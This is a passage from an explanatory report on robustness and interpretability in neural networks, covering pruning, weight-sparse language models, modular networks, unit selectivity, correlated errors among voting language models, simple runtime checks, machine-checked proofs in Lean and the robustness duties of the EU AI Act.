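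Larger networks can still have an advantage before pruning. When Kumar covered part of each digit, networks with 64 hidden units scored 0.862 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and networks with 24 scored 0.847. Kumar suggests that the extra units held a more redundant representation. The test did not include pruned networks, so it does not show whether a large network would keep its advantage after pruning. Diffenderfer and colleagues' results suggest that it could, with the right method.

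That method takes a lot of computation because rewinding requires training the network repeatedly. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), attempts to find the small network before training have had little success, and Frankle no longer thinks people should work on lottery tickets as a research area.

Some evidence also suggests that sparse weights help against attackers. *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites studies in which making weights sparser improved adversarial robustness, and others in which adversarial training made weights sparser.

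### Training with few weights

Pruning simplifies a network that has already learned to use all its connections. Gao and colleagues instead kept their language models sparse during training. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the model to zero. They tightened this limit during training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also limited activations less strictly, allowing about a quarter to be nonzero.

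The 16-fold reduction in circuit size was a much clearer gain in legibility than pruning gave. But in a model of a given size, making the weights sparser shrank the circuits and made predictions worse. Making the model larger without adding nonzero weights improved both, but a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an equally capable dense one. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that such models will ever match the most capable dense ones.

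Two follow-ups in 2026 examined how legible the models are. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tests weights one at a time. A program sets a weight to zero, finds the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and asks a language model to write a rule for when the weight matters. The program then restores the weight only where the rule applies. If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010, and restoring it in those places leaves a rise of 0.002, the rule accounts for 80% of the effect. To pass, a rule has to account for at least 75%, and restoring the weight everywhere else may recover at most 25%. The rule must also apply to no more than half of the text and keep working on new text.

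By this test, 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models had a reliable description. In two models with the same layout, trained on simple stories, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse one and 1.5% for the dense one. Even in the sparse models, most weights had no reliable description.

The other follow-up, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), is more critical. Drori found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks and mixed results on the third, but also found a problem with the search for circuits, which switches off parts of the model until only a few are left. Drori ran this search on a nonsense task that the model had never learned, in which the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search still found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. A real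 task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about ten parts.

Some circuits also failed to predict the full model's behaviour. In one task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people named in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences about a man and a woman, where choosing the opposite of the second person's gender also gives the right answer. Many of the circuits did this, so they failed when both people had the same gender. The full model was right in about 81% of those cases, so it must have been using another method. A small circuit can therefore be easy to read and still fail to predict behaviour in new cases. Drori silenced parts of the model differently from Gao and colleagues, in a way that gives smaller circuits and may make this problem worse. The results cast doubt on the search method, but leave open whether sparse training itself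 makes models easier to understand.

### What is known about the robustness of sparse models

No published study seems to compare how well weight-sparse and dense language models withstand damage, changed conditions or attacks. There is reason to expect sparse models to be less robust to damage, because the limit on weights discourages them from using more neurons than they need to represent something, which leaves less room for spares. When Gao and colleagues removed a sparse model's small circuit for a task and left the rest of the model intact, performance on that task fell severely. GPT-2 Small, a dense model, lost only 5% of its margin on the name task without its three name movers, but these are only part of a circuit, so the two results are not a fair comparison.

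Another hint comes from tests of individual weights. Many weights in the sparse models noticeably raised the loss when removed, but hardly any in the dense models did. However, a single weight is a larger share of a sparse model, so a fairer test would remove the same percentage of nonzero weights from both.

The same fact also affects the measure of legibility. A program that describes weights by removing them will do better when each removal has a larger effect, so some of the sparse models' advantage may just reflect their fragility. Fragility can't explain all of it, because the sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size.

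Sparse training does not remove all redundancy. In the circuit that tracks how deeply a list is nested, Gao and colleagues found several components that seemed to do the same thing and merged them by hand to simplify the description.

The only evidence on attacks is an example that came from reading this circuit. Gao and colleagues reasoned from the way the model averages its bracket signal that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should mislead it. The prediction was correct, and the model closed a simple list as if it were nested. Dense models of similar ability shared the model's weakness on long lists. In this case, legibility made the weakness easy to find, for an attacker as well as a developer, but did not create it.

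Some newer work tries to bring the benefits of sparsity to dense models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with extra components that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a double quotation with a single mark. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) splits the weights of a trained dense model into sparse pieces. A paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, discusses recovering a sparse model from a dense one by removing "interference weights", connections between features that are useless or harmful side effects of superposition. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*,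 report that circuits can be described as compactly with the ordinary neurons of dense models as with the features of sparse autoencoders.

If such methods work, they can make an existing model easier to understand without making it less robust, because they describe the model without changing it. Any loss of robustness would have to come from changing the model to suit the description.

### Networks that divide into modules

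In evolved networks, a cost on connections produced modules with clear roles. Daniel Filan and colleagues asked in 2021 whether ordinary training produces modules as well. They treated a network as a set of neurons joined by links, with the size of each weight as the strength of the link, and used a standard algorithm to divide the neurons into groups. Their score, the normalised cut, adds up the following fraction for every group:

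(strength of links leaving the group) / (total link strength of all neurons in the group)

Links inside a group count twice in the denominator, once for the neuron at each end. Suppose a network has two groups, each with internal links of total strength 9, and the links between them have total strength 2. Each denominator is then 2 × 9 + 2 = 20, and the score is 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. The score would be 0 if there were no links between the groups, and 1 if half of each group's link strength led to the other group.

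Trained networks were usually easier to divide into groups than untrained ones. A few very large weights alone could produce that result, so Filan and colleagues also compared each trained network with random networks made by shuffling its weights. The trained networks often scored better than the shuffled ones, though not always. They also found ways to encourage groups during training, which reduced accuracy only slightly in simple networks.

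An earlier version of the work found that small pruned networks divided into groups much more clearly if they had been trained with dropout. This is some evidence that training a network to withstand damage can make it more modular. The finding seems to conflict with Marshall and Kirchner's argument that dropout gives neurons mixed meanings. Both could be true if a network has distinct groups but spreads each group's work over neurons that are hard to interpret individually.

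A densely linked group of neurons does not necessarily have its own function. Shlomi Hod, Filan and others later tested whether such groups were specialised by removing whole groups and by checking whether the neurons in a group responded to similar features of the input. Groups found from the weights alone were more important and more consistent than random groups often enough to suggest some specialisation. Róbert Csordás and colleagues instead chose a function first, then searched for the weights that a network needed for it. They found that networks often failed to reuse weights when a task called for the same operation twice. As in the trained skull network, such duplication does not necessarily provide a backup.

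Other teams have trained networks to be modular. In 2023 Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark gave each neuron a position in space and penalised long connections during gradient training. Clune and colleagues had earlier used much the same idea with evolution. On small mathematical tasks, the networks trained by Liu and colleagues separated into visible parts that matched the structure of the problem. Satvik Golechha and colleagues penalised links between groups of neurons chosen in advance. They report that the groups learned different, smaller circuits for different classes of image, and they later extended the method to small language models.

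These experiments were designed to test legibility, and they don't show whether modular networks are more or less robust. The usual test for separate functions also makes this question hard to settle. If removing a group ruins only a network's recognition of ships, the group has a separate function, but the network also has no other group that can take over. A network with two groups for every job would fail this test despite being just as modular. Removing groups in pairs could distinguish a network with backup modules from one with no modules.

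Even without backups, modules might limit the harm from damage. A modular network that loses its ship detector can still recognise cats, whereas the same amount of damage to a non-modular network might make it slightly worse at everything. Which network is more robust depends on whether the user needs it to do most tasks well or all tasks tolerably.

### Units that respond to one class

The most direct test of the trade-off comes from Leavitt and Morcos, who changed how selective a network's units were and then measured two kinds of robustness. Selectivity here is the score from 0 to 1 that Morcos and colleagues had used in their ablation study. Leavitt and Morcos trained image classifiers to minimise

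classification loss − α × (average selectivity)

A positive α makes units more selective, and a negative α makes them less selective. This was applied to every layer except the last, which has to be selective for the network to classify anything.

Making units less selective improved condition robustness. On small photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, a ResNet18 trained normally was right 13.5% of the time, and one trained to have less selective units (α = −2) was right 17% of the time. Accuracy improved for all 15 kinds. The figures are low partly because they include severe corruption. Making units more selective had no effect up to a point and then made results worse.

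The result was the opposite for attacks, where networks with more selective units were more robust, and the difference grew as attacks got stronger. Strong pressure for selectivity reduced accuracy on ordinary images, so these networks did worse when attacks were very weak. The researchers checked whether the selective networks only seemed robust because their gradients had become useless to the attacker, and found that this did not fully explain the result.

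Both effects also worked in reverse. Training on a mixture of altered images, which improves condition robustness, made units less selective, while adversarial training made them more selective.

Corruption and attacks can differ in this way because spreading information over many units helps against random noise but not against an attacker who can shift them all in the same direction. Suppose a network averages the activations of 100 units, each of which measures the evidence for "dog". If noise shifts each activation by about 1 in a random direction, the shifts mostly cancel out and the average moves by only about 0.1. If an attacker shifts every activation by 1 in the same direction, the average moves by 1. Leavitt and Morcos found that units in less selective networks were more consistently sensitive to small changes in the input, which gives an attacker more to exploit. In the early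 layers, attacks also changed activations in many more independent directions than ordinary corruption did.

In this experiment, greater selectivity came with more of one kind of robustness and less of another. Whether robustness trades off against legibility therefore has no single answer, at least if legibility means having units that respond to one class. That is a narrow measure, however. A unit that detects wheels has an obvious role, but its selectivity is low because cars, trucks and bicycles all have wheels.

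### Robustness gains from single-meaning features

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Beyond Interpretability*. They trained a ResNet-18 on unlabelled images, then trained a simple classifier on its final layer. To give each unit in that layer a single meaning, they either prevented negative activations during training, which leaves most activations at zero, or replaced the units with the features of a sparse autoencoder. They then included some wrong labels in the classifier's training data. The table shows accuracy on photographs in 100 classes.

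| Wrong labels in training | Ordinary units | No negative activations | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 66.7% | 66.2% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 62.3% | 59.7% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 48.1% | 45.9% |

Coping with wrong labels is robustness to flawed training data, not to damage, changed conditions or attacks on a finished network. But classifiers trained on correct labels also did better with single-meaning features when the test images were noisy, which is robustness to changed conditions. The advantage grew with the amount of noise.

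To explain the results, Zhang and colleagues analysed two features that share one dimension as x₁ − x₂, the smallest case of superposition. With correct labels, this mixed value separates two classes better than x₁ alone because it carries information about both features. The advantage shrinks as more labels become wrong, and once a quarter are wrong, x₁ alone does better. In a larger simulation, with 40 concepts in 20 dimensions, mixed features were also better on clean data and worse on noisy data. If real networks behave the same way, those with single-meaning features have somewhat less capacity but are more stable.

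The team also tried a related constraint when adapting the language model Llama-2-7B-Chat to new tasks, a process that can undo safety training. After training on film reviews, the model's average score for harmful answers was 3.5 with the constraint and 7.9 without it. After training on a general set of instructions, the scores were almost the same, at 6.0 and 6.1. The team measured how many activations were zero but not whether the units had single meanings, so the results provide little evidence about legibility.

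On noisy images, these results seem to contradict those of Leavitt and Morcos, who found that more selective units made networks worse. The choice of layers is a more likely reason than a difference in definitions. Early layers usually detect edges and textures that many classes share, so forcing their units to favour one class may deprive later layers of useful information. Zhang and colleagues changed only the final representation, where units can respond to single classes with less harm to the network. Definitions don't fully explain the conflict, because Zhang and colleagues also scored a unit by how many of the images that activated it belonged to one class. Testing whether the layers explain it would mean applying both methods to the same network, one layer at a time, with the same corrupted images. Including attacks would also help, since Zhang and colleagues did not report them in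 their main experiments.

Researchers also disagree about how legibility affects ordinary performance. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, cites one study in which reducing single-meaning representation improved a model and another in which more of it was associated with greater capacity, and describes the question as unsettled. It also describes small networks in which adding neurons to each layer reduced the number of neurons with mixed meanings but required more computation. As with weight-sparse models, these networks had to be larger to be more legible.

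None of these experiments with single-meaning units tested how the networks respond to damage. If only one unit represents boathouses, losing it should matter more than losing one of many units that each carry a little of the information. Yet when Morcos and colleagues removed units from ordinary image classifiers, the most selective ones were no more important than the others. Other units may therefore carry some of the same information as a unit with an obvious meaning. Measuring how much would require removing units with obvious meanings together, from networks trained with and without the constraint.

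## Building systems that are robust and auditable

Training a language model with few weights makes it easier to interpret but takes far more computation. Builders can instead leave the learned parts opaque and make the system around them easy to check. How well this works depends mostly on whether the parts fail for different reasons and whether anyone can state exactly what the system should do.

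### Declared backups and shared failures

A bank that uses language models to flag suspicious payments could run three models from different companies, follow the majority and log every disagreement. Nobody would need ablation to find the backups, and an auditor could see from the log how often each model was outvoted. The bank would pay for about three times as much computing and would need staff to review the log.

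If three models vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 1% of the time independently of the others, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, by the formula for triple modular redundancy. But if a tenth of each model's errors have a cause that affects all three, such as a misleading phrase in their shared instructions, all three are wrong together 0.1% of the time, and voting cannot correct those errors.

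| Error rate of each model | Majority wrong if errors are independent | Majority wrong if a tenth of errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.73% | 1.09% |
| 1% | 0.030% | 0.124% |
| 0.1% | 0.00030% | 0.0102% |

The gap widens as the models improve. If the models share a tenth of their errors, voting can reduce errors at most tenfold, however good the models are.

Shared errors make the system harder to audit as well as less robust, because the log has no entry when all three models agree on a wrong answer. If errors were independent at the 1% rate, this would happen in only about one in 300 of the majority's mistakes, so the log would record nearly all of them. If a tenth of errors were shared, it would happen in about 80% of the majority's mistakes.

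In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Most were very reliable, and six never failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests. They did so on 1,255, including two tests on which eight versions failed.

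About half of the faults involved more than one version. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means they do. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, and the shared faults affected versions from both universities. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They stressed that voting could still help, though less than the theory of independent failures predicts.

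*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three.

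Their figures also indicate which mistakes the voting removed. One program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for more than half of the average for single programs, but any two good programs can outvote it. Another 18 programs each failed between 100 and 1,000 times. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them. No group of three failed more than 419 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 5,406 contain at least two of the 18 programs. If those 18 all failed on the same 419 tests, the average group would fail 131 times. This matches the reported figure, so one shared mistake probably caused almost all the failures that survived the vote.

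### Whether different models fail differently

Different language models often make the same mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when different companies had made the models.

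By one measure, a panel of n voters whose errors have an average correlation φ is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)φ) independent voters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models that judged how pairs of sentences were related, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. An answer counted as right if it matched what most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

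Using models from different families seems an obvious remedy, but it may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, this happens at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.36. Both models then accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while reducing both error rates to 15% at the original correlation lowers it to 6.8%. In the experiments, which read the models' judgments from their activations, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation by about 0.10. But shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way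 of reading the activations, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

A builder should therefore measure how often models fail together, using questions with known answers. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that a vote cannot be right when every model is wrong. In one test, all 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems. That was more than twice the rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models, although it was only 17 problems. The same measurements can show that voting is not worthwhile. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

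Diversity still helps software somewhat. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that voting among three LLM-written programs gave 43% of the benefit expected if the programs failed independently, and less than 30% if the same model wrote all three. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

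Two versions may be enough if the system can stop safely when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe the flap and slat controls of the Airbus A310 aircraft, which disconnected if two programs' outputs differed by too much. Swedish State Railways used a similar arrangement around Gothenburg, where a disagreement turned the signals red. These systems didn't have to determine which program was right, but they couldn't detect a mistake that both programs made.

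### A simple check around an opaque part

Thompson and Layzell suggested putting a complex evolved circuit inside an error-recovery system simple enough for engineers to verify formally. If the recovery system detected a failure, it could reset the circuit to a safe state. Nogueira and colleagues mention related methods from software engineering, including recovery blocks, which use acceptance tests to guard alternative versions of a program, and rollback, which returns a system to an earlier safe state.

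For example, a neural network could control a train's speed while a small program applied the brakes before the train got too close to a red signal to stop in time. A train moving at speed v and braking at rate a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 0.5 metres per second squared, that is 400 metres, plus a margin for the brakes to respond. Engineers can check the program, the brakes and the distance sensor without knowing how the network works. If all three work, the network cannot drive the train past a red signal, even on an input that nobody tested or that an attacker chose.

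The guarantee covers only that rule, so the network could still run the train late or stop it between stations for no reason. The arrangement also needs a safe state to fall back on, such as stopping the train. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so the A310's controls could safely disconnect only because the crew had other procedures for landing.

How much a recovery system helps depends mainly on what its check detects. If the opaque part fails with probability p, the check catches a share c of the failures, and recovery works in a share r of those, the chance of an uncorrected failure is

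p(1 − c) + pc(1 − r)

With p at 1%, c at 95% and r at 99%, this is about 0.06%. Perfect recovery would reduce it only to 0.05%, because the check would still miss the remaining failures. A stricter check would catch more of them but would probably also interrupt the system more often when nothing was wrong.

For some tasks, checking the answer is as hard as finding it. A complete check on Thompson's tone circuit would have to identify the tone itself, which would make the evolved circuit unnecessary. A simpler check could measure the chip's temperature and shut the circuit down outside the 10-degree range in which it evolved. This would address a known weakness but would not detect unknown ones, such as any caused by ageing.

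Recovery can also hide a deteriorating part, much as the backup pumps at Three Mile Island hid the closed valves. The system should record every recovery so that an auditor can see whether recoveries are becoming more common.

### Auditing a system that has backups

Auditors need more than a system's outputs to establish some claims about its internal parts. The table lists some common claims and how to test them.

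| Claim | Test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The system survives the loss of any one part | Disable each part in turn, in several operating conditions | Losses of several parts from one cause |
| Engineers have removed a behaviour | Run the changed system on varied inputs, then look for backups by joint ablation | Rare inputs that bring the behaviour back |
| A circuit explains a behaviour | Report circuit size at several levels of faithfulness and try new kinds of input | Other mechanisms that untested inputs would use |
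| The system works across a range of conditions | Test inside the range as well as at its limits | Combinations of conditions that nobody tried |
| The system resists attacks | Use the strongest known attacks of a stated size | Stronger or different attacks |

Joint ablation matters most when a company says it has removed something. It adds little work if the auditor already knows the main parts. The auditor should also choose the levels of faithfulness before seeing the results. For example, a company presenting Elimadi's comparison of two versions of GPT-2 Small could have made the difference in circuit size disappear or look large by choosing which single level to report.

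Testing across conditions takes time because showing that failures are rare requires many tests. If n independent tests produce no failures, an auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so 300 tests without a failure are enough to show a rate below 1%. Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish such reliability or show that separately written versions of a program fail independently at that level.

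Backups need their own regular tests because they can fail unnoticed. A backup that fails on average once in ten years will be out of order about 5% of the time if engineers test it yearly, and about 0.4% of the time if they test it monthly. Each test costs money and may briefly interrupt the system.

For voting models, Gorbett and colleagues propose a test for shared errors that needs no answer key. The auditor gives two models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true one. The auditor can be sure of those six shared errors. In the other four pairs, both models reject the true claim, and the auditor can't distinguish this from agreement on the right answer.

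Finally, the audit should state which kind of robustness it tested. Freiesleben and Grote's four-part definition is a convenient format for this. For example, an audit might report that "accuracy fell by at most two percentage points when we disabled any one of the 12 units, at temperatures from 0 to 40 °C." Another auditor can repeat that test, and readers can see that it did not cover the loss of two units or a deliberate attack.

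### Checking a proof without reading it

Some systems allow much stronger audits, even if nobody can follow their working. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have real part ½, and it has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Written versions came to more than 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

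The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. They used four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard:

1. The formal statement has to mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, and experts had examined it.
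2. The code has to compile, and dozens of people reported that it did.
3. The code has to prove that statement and not a similar one. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.
4. Every step has to follow the rules of logic. Several independently written proof checkers accepted the whole proof.

People had to understand only the statement and its definitions, which are far shorter than the proof. The checkers needed no information about how Claude found the proof.

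On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it proves the same theorems, and six checkers accepted it after five hours. Explaining the argument is taking longer. Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the original, a working draft written with AI, still reduces the central inequality to 13 hypotheses that it does not prove outright. Mathematicians could therefore be sure of the result before they understood the proof.

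The checkers are a form of declared redundancy, and they can share failures too. In July 2026, Paulson's *Why is it all in the kernel?* described a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof exploited a bug in Lean's own checker, and a separately written checker also accepted it. Paulson compared storing proofs for a second check to towing a spare car that also fails to start, and he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught such an error.

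Lean's developers responded by looking for specific causes of error that the checkers might share, as Knight and Leveson had recommended for software. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new checker with a formal proof that rules out programming mistakes in its checking method. A bug in the software that compiles or runs this checker could still cause an error, so the developers also wrote a version in another programming language, Rust. The same bug is very unlikely to exist in both languages' tools. The checkers are still not fully independent, because Lean's official checker verified the new checker's proof.

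An auditor also has to check what a proof assumes. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a false proof that Lean accepted because two ways of running the same code gave different answers. The trick was visible in the proof's list of assumptions, which included the assumption that the compiler could be trusted. Rubinstein found that the Riemann proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

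A correct proof is of little use if it proves the wrong statement. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026, about 290 of them with Lean code. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mathstodon, Buzzard wrote that in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

For many learned systems, nobody can write a formal statement of correct behavior. No formula defines which photographs show a dog or which payments are suspicious, so a checker has nothing to compare the system's answers with. Engineers can sometimes prove a narrower property, for example that no alteration smaller than a certain size changes the classifier's answer for a given image. That would establish adversarial robustness for the image, but the classifier could still be mislabeling a cat as a dog.

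### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, covers many systems that have no complete formal specification, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the level of accuracy and robustness that the provider tested, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. The article does not require a full account of how the system works internally.

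Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to faults within the system (damage robustness) and in its environment (condition robustness). They must also resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour, including through adversarial examples. The article lists technical redundancy, such as backups or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve robustness.

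An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used for listed purposes, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

A provider could meet both articles with declared backups, since a second model does not stop anyone from interpreting the output. Redundancy hidden inside a trained network might make a fault harder to trace, but would not necessarily conflict with Article 13. A larger weakness is that Article 15 does not specify how independent backups must be. Three copies of one model are technically redundant, yet an input that makes one fail will usually make them all fail. An auditor could tell whether backups are independent only from figures on how often they fail together.
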